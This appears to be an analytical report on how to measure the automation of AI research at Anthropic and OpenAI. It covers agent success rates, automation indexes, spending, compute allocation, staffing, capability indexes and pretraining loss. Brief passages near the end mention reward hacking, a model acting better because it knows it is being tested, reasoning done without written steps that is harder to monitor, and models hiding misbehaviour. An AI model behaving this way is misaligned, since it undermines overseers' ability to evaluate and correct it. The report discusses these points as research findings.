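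Anthropic has used its session logs to study judgement. It picked 129 moments from January to March 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

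Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, so the 64% score does not show that the model has better judgement than researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models on the first set is more informative, though with 129 moments each score has a margin of error of about nine points. Choosing the next step in a debugging session is a much narrower task than choosing between research proposals, and the models in TASTE did little better than chance at the latter.

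### How often agents succeed

Success rates are more informative than activity counts, which rise even when an agent runs for hours and fails. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to sort researchers' requests by how long a person would need to complete them and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over roughly the same six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

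The reported success rate therefore depends heavily on how a company defines success. Suppose researchers delegate 100 long tasks and 60 succeed, 32 of them after a person intervenes. A company could report a success rate of 60% for people and agents working together, or 28% for agents alone. The November figures count only successes without intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

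OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated, so the increase may come partly from better choices of task. If a team delegated equal numbers of monitoring tasks (79% success rate) and inference-coding tasks (25%), its overall success rate would be 52%. If it then switched to four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to 68% without the agents improving. Conversely, as people come to trust agents more, they may hand over harder problems, which keeps the success rate down even though the agents are getting better.

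A company could separate the two effects by running each new model on a fixed set of past tasks. That would cost more than analysing logs, and the tasks would gradually stop resembling current work. It would still be a useful check every few months, as long as the company kept the tasks and their solutions out of the training data.

The September results also leave out tasks whose outcome the AI judge could not determine. The outcome is easier to determine for a program that has to pass a test than for an open-ended analysis. If agents are better at writing such programs than at open-ended analysis, leaving out the uncertain cases makes them look more successful than they are.

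Even so, OpenAI's figures look low compared with benchmark results. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week, whereas in October OpenAI's agents succeeded on just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them. The two sets of tasks differ, and the October work may not all have used that model. But the roughly tenfold difference is consistent with the large gap Naam found between benchmarks and work inside companies.

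Anthropic's success rate is higher, at 76% in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer does not know in advance what the answer looks like. In one, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to one obscure setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

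Anthropic's 76% and OpenAI's 46% are not comparable enough to conclude that Anthropic's agents are more reliable. Anthropic sorts sessions by how open-ended the problem is, while OpenAI sorts tasks by how long a person would take, and open-ended problems don't always take longer than precisely specified ones. Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether a session clearly succeeded without corrections, while OpenAI uses its own automated judge. Neither company has published both judges' ratings of the same sessions, which would be the most direct way to compare the judges.

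### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic intends its September index to cover all of its AI research and development, including work that involves no code. The index uses Epoch AI's automation ratings. At level 4, Claude "leads" a task, which means it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. In an example from the company, Claude diagnoses and repairs a broken data pipeline, tests the repair, then asks an engineer whether to deploy it.

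By this definition, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. More than 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

To build the index, Anthropic sampled records of work from July 2026, including Slack messages and other internal documents. It listed about 15,000 tasks and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most detailed. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader then assigned the automation level. The index weights tasks by human working time.

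The weighting prevents large amounts of trivial agent work from dominating the result, since tasks that need almost no human time count for little. But, as with Amdahl's law, the result depends on whether the hours were measured before or after people began using AI. Suppose two kinds of task each took people 20 hours a week before AI. Claude now leads one of them, which takes people two hours a week to supervise, while the other still takes 20. Claude leads half of the work if the weights are the old hours, but only 9% if they are the current ones. With current hours, the index could fall as Claude became better at the tasks it already leads, because people would spend less time on them.

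The steep rise since February may also be partly due to the cut-off between levels. A task counts in full toward the 26% once Claude can do most of it from a broad request, but not at all while Claude needs close direction, even if it does large parts of the work. A moderate improvement in the model could therefore move many tasks past the cut-off at once. In August, more than 64% of the work was at "collaborates", the level just below, so another large jump is possible without an equally large change in what Claude can do. Publishing the share of work at every level each time would make such jumps easier to interpret.

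Using Claude to grade Claude's contribution is a more serious weakness. A separate grader built on the same family of models may share Claude's blind spots. Written records are also likely to miss some human work, such as a conversation in which a senior researcher talks a colleague out of a bad experiment. If the grader has only Claude's long log and the final result, it could rate Claude as having led a task whose most important decision came from a person. Anthropic has good reason to automate the grading, because people could not easily review 15,000 tasks every few months, but staff who did the work could rate a random sample of the same tasks to show how large this error is.

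The 26% is compatible with Claude's 80% share of merged code, because an engineer who gives Claude detailed instructions for each function may type none of the code and still lead the task, and much research involves no merged code at all. The 26% is not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, which measures how often agents succeed on the tasks people choose to give them. If researchers delegated only one task a month and the agent always finished it, the success rate would be 100%, but AI would lead almost none of the research.

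OpenAI and Anthropic both use Epoch AI's scheme, but OpenAI sorts tokens by phase of research, while Anthropic rates tasks by level of automation. Their figures would be much easier to compare if each company rated its tasks by level of automation within each phase, weighted them by the hours people would need without AI, and had the other company's model grade a sample.

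## Spending, computing power, staff and working time

Automation should also change what a company spends its research budget on and how its researchers spend their time. A company that gives more work to AI agents will spend more on computing relative to wages, use more of its chips for its own staff, and perhaps eventually employ fewer researchers. Capital share, the division of computing power, headcount and working time measure these changes. These metrics cover research that produces no code, and finance and personnel departments already have much of the data. However, each metric can also change for reasons unrelated to automation.

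### Capital share

Chan and colleagues define the capital share of AI research spending as

capital share = (computing costs for research / total research costs) × 100

The capital share is a share of total spending, which includes labour, computing and all other costs. A company that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 80%. If agents replaced half of the $1 billion in other spending and added $200 million to computing costs, the share would rise to about 89%.

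A rise in computing prices can have almost the same effect. If prices rise by 50% and the company buys as much computing as before, its computing bill is $6 billion and its capital share is about 86%, although agents do no more of the work. Falling prices can hide automation. If prices halved while agents took over the work behind that half of the other costs, the share would be 81%, almost exactly where it started. A company could largely solve this problem by also publishing the share at constant prices.

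The capital share also depends on researchers' pay. If competition for researchers doubled the company's other costs to $2 billion, the share would fall to 67%, regardless of how much work the agents were doing. The share moves less and less as it approaches 100%. At 80%, computing costs four times as much as everything else, at 90% nine times, and at 95% nineteen times. METR's preferred version, the ratio of computing to labour costs, makes changes near the top of the range easier to see.

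Chan and colleagues rate capital share as highly feasible to measure because companies already track research spending for their budgets and taxes. They suggest that standard tax definitions of research could help outsiders compare companies. Published accounts are less helpful because their research line usually combines salaries with computing and often includes ordinary product development. Two companies doing identical research could also report different shares if one buys its chips and spreads the cost over several years, while the other rents chips and pays for them as it uses them.

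Even an accurate capital share counts all spending on computing as free of human labour, although part of that money pays the people who design chips, build data centres and keep the power on. Chan and colleagues mention a broader measure from the economist Philip Trammell, the network-adjusted capital share, which would reflect how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. As a rough illustration, if $1.5 billion of the $4 billion spent on computing ultimately went on wages at suppliers, and the other $1 billion was all wages, only half of the research budget would be free of human labour.

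The adjusted figure measures something different from the ordinary one. A company with no human researchers could have an ordinary capital share close to 100% and still depend on thousands of people at its suppliers. Its research would be automated, but it could not keep expanding its computing power without those people. The adjusted share is much harder to calculate than a figure from one company's accounts because it would require data from suppliers and their suppliers.

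### Where the computing power goes

Knowing what a company's chips are doing helps to explain a change in its capital share. Chan and colleagues propose dividing computing power among the stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference (running models for the company's own staff, including as research agents) and use by customers. Growth in internal inference alone would say little, because a growing company uses more of everything. They suggest comparing it with customer use, as in this invented example:

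| Use of computing power (units) | First year | Company doubles in size | Company doubles and automates more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| Experiments | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Internal agents | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Customers | 45 | 90 | 70 |
| Internal agents per 100 units of customer use | 11 | 11 | 43 |

Internal agents use more computing power in both of the later cases, but their use grows faster than customers' use only in the last one. The two cases would have looked the same if the company had published only its total.

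This comparison also has weaknesses. The ratio rises if customers leave or if a company keeps its best model for internal use, and it falls if investors push the company to serve more customers. A more efficient model might also do the same research with fewer chips. Some of the computing that agents cause appears in other rows of the table. When an agent launches 50 experiments, for example, the computing they use is counted under experiments. A company could capture this by also recording whether a person or an agent started each job.

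How computing power is divided can change quickly because of rules rather than automation. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI's restrictions on Astra moved chips to other models. An average over several months would be less sensitive to such changes.

Collecting the data should be fairly easy for the companies. They plan large training runs months ahead and reserve hardware for them. Chan and colleagues suggest using one automatic classifier to label jobs on the chips and another to label the logs of internal agents. Getting companies to publish the results is harder, because the division reveals their resources and strategy. Many leading companies stopped disclosing how much computing they use for initial training in 2024, though the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. Outsiders can estimate the broad division from what companies spend, as Epoch AI did in 2025, but such estimates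 are too coarse to track internal agents closely.

### What agents cost compared with researchers

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of internal agents a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million, respectively. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

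The median is a poor guide to the total. In August, the top tenth of researchers must have added at least $700 a day to the average, and those between the median and the top tenth at least another $240. The average was therefore above $900, possibly far above. Calculating a capital share requires this average, but the median is better for judging how a typical researcher works.

OpenAI's November report also compares agent use with the cost of human labour. It lists this comparison among the inputs to research, separately from outputs such as experiments, which seems right. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 a working day, or $1 million a year, agents at $600 a day cost 15% as much and agents at $7,000 a day cost 175% as much. Agents that cost 175% as much as a researcher don't necessarily do 1.75 times the work, and the ratio can fall as automation advances. If agents became ten times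 cheaper per task and researchers gave them five times as many tasks, the cost of agents would halve.

These dollar amounts use the prices that OpenAI charges its customers, which are probably higher than its own cost of running the models. But when chips are scarce, OpenAI could have sold the computing power that a researcher's agents use, so the customer price may be close to the revenue it gives up. In either case, a price cut would immediately reduce the measured value of agent use, even if the agents did the same work.

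The rapid growth is also recent. Emberson fitted a trend that can change slope partway through, and the estimate that this spending doubles about every month describes only the latest period. Twelve monthly doublings would multiply spending by 4,096, so this pace cannot last long.

A company's willingness to pay for agents is some evidence that they are useful, but the researcher who starts an agent usually doesn't pay for it. Staff may also have reasons to use agents more than they need. In April 2026 Meta introduced a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that tracks how many tokens each team uses. The Next Web points out that the leaderboard, like OpenAI's usage data, measures input rather than the value of the output. Once a team's spending affects its reputation, spending becomes a much less useful measure of automation.

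### Why headcount may rise before it falls

Using agents for part of researchers' work may not reduce the number of researchers a company needs, because automating part of a job can make the person who does the rest more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) analyses jobs in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others. Workers in the model have a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, they spend the freed time on the remaining tasks and do them better.

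A small version of the model has three tasks and a worker with 30 hours, where each hour spent on a task adds one point to its quality. The value of the work is the three qualities multiplied together:

- With no automation, the worker spends 10 hours on each task: 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000.
- A machine does one task at quality 10, and the worker spends 15 hours on each of the others: 10 × 15 × 15 = 2,250.
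- Machines do two tasks at quality 10, and the worker spends all 30 hours on the last: 10 × 10 × 30 = 3,000.

The worker now does only one of the three tasks, but the work is worth three times as much as before. Handing over the last task to a machine of the same quality would bring the value back down to 1,000. Automating the first task is worthwhile if the machine's quality is above about 4.4, but the threshold rises to 7.5 for the second task and 30 for the third, because the worker does the remaining tasks better each time one is automated. One of Gans and Goldfarb's main points is that automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so adding up the share of tasks that AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

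A company with plenty of worthwhile research to do might respond to such gains by hiring. It might also pay more, since labour income in the model can rise under partial automation, and that would hold down the capital share even as automation spread. Once machines could do the last task well enough, the company would have no reason to employ the researcher. So a company could be close to full automation while its headcount is steady or rising.

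It is less certain whether AI research works like this. The model suits jobs where an almost complete result is nearly worthless. aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe. OpenAI describes adding an improvement to one of its main models in similar terms, with capabilities advancing when "all the steps go right together". But a team can throw away a bad experiment and run another, which takes time and chips without spoiling the good ones. Multiplication therefore seems to describe a large training run better than it describes a hundred small tests.

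Some evidence from earlier technology suggests that the remaining work gains value. Bessen, Denk and Meng (2022) studied job advertisements and found that companies that adopted information technology asked for more diverse skills and offered higher pay at every skill level. But the software could rarely take over most of a job, so their result is more relevant to the early stages of automation than to the end.

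Chan and colleagues suggest making headcount more informative by counting only researchers, not sales, legal or product staff, and separating them by team and seniority. Otherwise, a stable total could hide the fact that a company had stopped hiring junior researchers or moved people from safety research to model training. Outsiders can track some of these changes through LinkedIn. But hiring also depends on funding, the job market and changes of strategy. The figure most often made public is a company-wide total, which contains almost no information about research.

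Chan and colleagues also want to know whether the performance of individual researchers is becoming more unequal. The gap could grow quickly if a few people learn to direct dozens of agents while others barely use them. Agent use at OpenAI is uneven, with the 90th percentile at almost 12 times the median, but heavier use doesn't necessarily mean better performance. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring performance by completed goals, code contributions, salaries and computing budgets, but each measure has problems. Agents inflate code contributions, and a large computing budget may reflect seniority. Research also pays off irregularly, so someone with nothing to report for a year may be close to an important result. Salaries at least reflect a considered judgement, though they adjust slowly and depend on what rival companies offer.

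### How researchers spend their time

Automation should change how researchers spend their time before it changes headcount, because researchers can change how they work long before their employer changes its hiring plans. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. If so, good records of working time would show where the bottlenecks are. They would also supply the pre-automation hours needed for the bottleneck formula and Anthropic's index, if companies start recording before the work changes much further.

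OpenAI's November report treats the division of researchers' time as another input to research. Chan and colleagues propose collecting this data with software that uses AI to recognise what is on a researcher's screen. The software would separate traditional activities, such as writing code, designing experiments and reading papers, from work with AI, such as writing prompts, reviewing output and working out why an agent has gone wrong. A shift from the first group to the second would be strong evidence of automation. The company would publish both the mean and the median for each activity. If six researchers in ten never directed agents and the other four spent all their time directing them, the median share of time spent directing agents would be zero and the mean would be 40%.

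Tracking how staff spend their time can invade their privacy, because software that can detect whether someone is reviewing code can also detect when they are reading private messages or looking for another job. People who think that managers will see the results may also start to fake activity, for example by leaving an agent's output open on the screen while they do something else. A company could reduce both problems by processing the recordings on each person's own computer, deleting them immediately and passing on only team totals. It could also track a random sample of weeks instead of the whole year. Detailed results might still reveal research priorities to competitors, so the published categories would have to be fairly broad.

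The software would miss some of the most important work, such as solving a problem on a walk or deciding to drop a project after a conversation in the corridor. Screen time also does not measure mental effort, and an hour spent checking an agent's subtle mistake may be more tiring than an hour of writing code. It is unclear how to record an hour when somebody reads a paper while four agents work in the background. Short interviews with a sample of staff could fill some of these gaps, but they would again rely on memory.

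Percentages of time are easiest to interpret together with headcount. A company might have 1,000 researchers who spend half their time writing code and, two years later, 2,000 researchers who spend a fifth of their time on it. The share has fallen by 60%, but the amount of human coding has fallen by only 20%, from the equivalent of 500 full-time people to 400. Agents may be writing far more code than before, but most of the fall in the percentage comes from the new researchers and the other work they do.

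## Measuring how fast AI capabilities improve

A company could hand most of its research to agents without its models improving any faster. Checking whether they are requires measuring the models themselves over several years, but Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to stop being useful within one to three years, once the best models get nearly everything right. A capabilities index puts many benchmarks, easy and hard, on one scale, so researchers can compare a 2023 model with a 2026 model even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

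### How a capabilities index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows a method that psychologists use to score exams, called item response theory. Each AI model has an ability, θ, and each benchmark has a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark, from 0 to 1, is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point. Take an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and a hard one with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2:

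| Model's ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 73% | 12% |
| 160 | 88% | 50% |
| 170 | 95% | 88% |

The easy benchmark is better for distinguishing models at 140 and 150 on the index, and the hard one is far better for distinguishing models at 160 and 170. If one model is tested only on the easy benchmark and another only on the hard one, and both score 50%, their index scores still differ by 20 points.

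Epoch AI starts with only the scores, and a computer searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces them. Epoch AI explains that a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. Each estimate depends on the other, but overlapping results narrow the possibilities. For example, GPT-5 mini got 78% on a set of mock mathematics competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a harder set. The first benchmark's difficulty should therefore be below the model's ability, and the second's above it.

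The scores determine only differences, because adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. It requires at least four benchmark results to score a model, and older models' values can shift slightly when new results arrive.

Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain on its index to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Any claim about acceleration relies on this, and whether it holds depends on the choice of curve. With another curve, the models could stay in the same order but be spaced differently, turning a straight trend into a bent one. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, which is somewhat reassuring because the time horizon comes from a quite different method.

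Faults in the benchmarks also affect the index. Developers can train models for popular tests, and they may publish only flattering results. Epoch AI reduces the problem of selective publication by running its own tests and reporting the results whatever the outcome.

### The record and the companies' own versions

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2's score was above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A week later GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record, according to Hong. In September Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, the rise from 169 to 174 would take about four months.

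Epoch AI's index mostly covers models that outsiders can test. Anthropic and OpenAI have built their own versions, which can include models they haven't released. Anthropic started from Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks, according to *Epoch AI*, an outside writer's page of notes. Anthropic's version, which this report calls the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models have been tested on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two scales is weak and values on them aren't directly comparable. Todd's best guess is that the AECI has more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics at the top end. OpenAI lists its version among its measures of research output, alongside experiments and lines of code.

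On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's scores up to November 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), including scores for three unreleased models. The best of the three scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on the same index, but Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with the settings available to the public.

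### Comparing slopes before and after a date

The usual way to look for an acceleration is to fit one straight line to the scores before some date and another to the scores after it. If the first line rises by 12 points a year and the second by 24, the pace of progress has doubled. The date is hard to choose. Anthropic tried two when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the AECI trend rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 after it, an acceleration of 1.9 times. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the trend rose by 15.7 points a year before and 67.4 after, an acceleration of 4.3 times. The 4.3 figure depends almost entirely on one large step between two models released two months apart.

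A one-time jump in a capability index can look like a lasting acceleration for quite a while. Suppose an index rises by 12 points a year, jumps by six points when a company trains an unusually large model, and then goes on rising by 12 a year. Measured from just before the jump, progress appears twice as fast after six months, 1.5 times as fast after a year and 1.25 times as fast after two years. It takes results from several more models to tell whether the underlying rate has changed.

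Todd considered four explanations for the Mythos Preview jump. The first was chance, or Anthropic catching up on tests where it had lagged. The second was that Anthropic had increased its training compute by an amount it couldn't keep repeating, which would fit the model's price, about five times that of its predecessor. The third was that models had learned general skills that help on all long tasks, and the fourth was that AI had already made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, supported that view at the time, since it was only about one point above the old trend line, whereas Mythos Preview was about six points above.

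The choice of models matters at least as much as the date. This table uses Kaplan's figures and simply divides the gain by the time between the first and last model:

| Models compared | AECI | Points per year | Speed relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 – February 2025) | 130 → 140.5 | 16 | 1 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 (June – November 2026) | 169.9 → 179.4 | 23 | 1.4 |
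| Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 (August – November 2026) | 174.6 → 179.4 | 19 | 1.2 |
| Unreleased models (August – November 2026) | 175.8 → 186.3 | 42 | 2.7 |
| Fable 5.1 to the best unreleased model (August – November 2026) | 174.6 → 186.3 | 47 | 3.0 |

These are crude estimates from pairs of models, and a proper fit would use all the models. Even so, the estimates of how much the same company sped up over the same few months range from 1.2 to three times. The last row is the least fair comparison because it starts with a released model and ends with an unreleased one. Any chart that includes unreleased models only at its right-hand end has the same problem.

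Release dates can mislead even when a company releases every model. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months, each ten points better than the last. It releases the first after six months of safety testing, the second after three and the third immediately. The releases are three months apart, so progress looks twice as fast as it was. Outsiders rarely know when staff first used a model, but dating models that way would avoid this problem and is more relevant to automation, since a model can speed up a company's research before customers have it.

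METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities have recently improved about 1.9 times as fast as before also depends on which models are included and what kind of trend is fitted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with only public models, only Opus models, and only the largest model of each period, and concluded that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one also matched the data well.

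A more systematic approach is to test which curve predicts best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, tested its predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. It also used four ways of choosing which AI models to include, partly because a company that releases models more often can appear to be advancing faster when it isn't.

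Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, best predicted three of the measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests). The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so the results established that progress had sped up but not exactly how fast it now was. The fourth measure, from a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

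That acceleration began well before agents could do much AI research. Epoch AI dates it to April 2024, when the best ECI score began rising 90% faster. The change came with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, an example of how progress can speed up because people find a better method.

The same explanation might account for Anthropic's recent acceleration. In a 2026 comment on the running page *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist separated the trend by company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The overall record sped up in 2024 because OpenAI held it then, and Anthropic has since taken the lead. nostalgebraist asks why the second acceleration should be due to coding agents when the first, of about the same size, could not have been. This is a good objection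 to treating a steeper slope as evidence of automation, but it doesn't rule automation out, because two changes of similar size can have different causes, and agents were much better by late 2025.

### Compute efficiency

The ECI rises both when researchers invent better methods and when a company trains a larger model with existing methods. Compute efficiency separates these two causes by measuring the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a company needed 100 units of computation last year to train a model that scores 150 on the ECI, and needs 50 this year, compute efficiency has doubled.

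A company can measure this directly by training the same small model twice, once with last year's methods and once with this year's, and comparing how much computation each needs to reach the same score. Outsiders have to use statistics. Epoch AI combines its capability scores with estimates of the compute behind each model, then works out how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. Suppose the data show that ten times the compute adds 15 points, and that models trained with the same compute gain seven points a year. A year of better software is then worth as much as multiplying compute by

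10^(7/15) ≈ 2.9

so efficiency nearly triples each year. If ten times the compute added only ten points, the same seven points would be a fivefold gain. Historical data don't distinguish these cases very well, because the leading companies used both better methods and more compute almost every year.

Efficiency gains that depend on scale also complicate measurement. A new method might save 10% of the computation in a small experiment and 80% in the largest training run. The efficiency gain is 1.1-fold in the first case and fivefold in the second, and both figures are correct. If a company moves to larger runs, its measured efficiency will rise even if nobody has had a new idea. Small tests are affordable but would miss most of this gain. Testing at large scale would be more informative, but a company has little reason to pay to train a large model with outdated methods just to measure the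 difference.

Measured efficiency also depends on which computation is counted. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. A company that used a lot of compute to generate better training data could need much less for its final run without reducing its total use. Counting only the final run would then show a dramatic improvement in efficiency, even though the whole research programme might be no more efficient.

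### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI has proposed a measure that works earlier in a model's development. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model still is. For a passage of N tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next,

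loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its average loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI developers should compare their models in this way. He thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, which is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. A single number can therefore summarise a wide range of abilities. That number doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as a benchmark does, and a company can calculate it before reinforcement learning begins, which might give early warning of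 abilities nobody has yet thought to test.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross any limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He did not propose a level for the first limit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

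OpenAI also published results for its own models. These are losses, though news reports often call them perplexity. The loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to the data. In this fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

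The ECI did not speed up nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible reason from a METR note of 5 December, which is that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. The loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but in most tests a model writes a long answer, and a better predictor might make worse use of the extra length. METR presents this only as a hypothesis. OpenAI also calculated the loss on a fixed sample from its own codebase, so the trend may have more to do with predicting code than text in general.

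The sharp bend in the line doesn't show that AI caused it, either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger base models, and Brockman had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. Solving the pretraining problem would have let the company apply all that research, along with computing power it hadn't yet been able to use. gw thinks this should be the default explanation until somebody rules it out. That seems reasonable, especially since the bend's date matches the model's.

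Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's losses in return. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the two companies' losses cannot be compared directly, because each company uses its own text and units. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, it fell from 0.250 to 0.237 among released models, about 1.3 times as fast as in the earlier period. If the endpoint is the unreleased November model, at 0.225, the loss fell about 2.4 times as fast. Either way, Anthropic's acceleration by this measure is much smaller than OpenAI's.

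Kaplan regards pretraining loss as an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't register improvements from reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards. His comparison with the AECI makes this clear:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
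| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o, but their losses are almost the same. A limit set at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

Kaplan also argues that companies could easily make the loss look worse than it should. They could change how training winds down, train partly on something other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. These changes don't have to harm the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To look weaker on the ECI, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie about its results. This objection applies mainly to using loss to set limits. Loss could still be useful for tracking progress, because companies have much less reason to distort the figure if a lower loss has no consequences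 for them.

Kaplan's remaining worry is that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models from the same generation, the larger ones behaved better, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may explain some of its good behaviour, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. More pretraining also carries a risk, because OpenAI has found that models with lower losses can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that better models also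 make better monitors.

He would keep the loss as an early warning and add capability scores for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. The combination is clearly better for measuring the rate of progress than any one of these alone. If a company published the loss and index score for every model, along with the date staff first used it, outsiders could see whether an acceleration began in pretraining or later.

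### Whether safety research is keeping pace

Safety research has no widely used counterpart to the ECI, and one would be harder to build, partly because models can hide their misbehaviour. Simply comparing the safety scores of successive models would also mix up the quality of the safety methods with how hard each model is to make safe.

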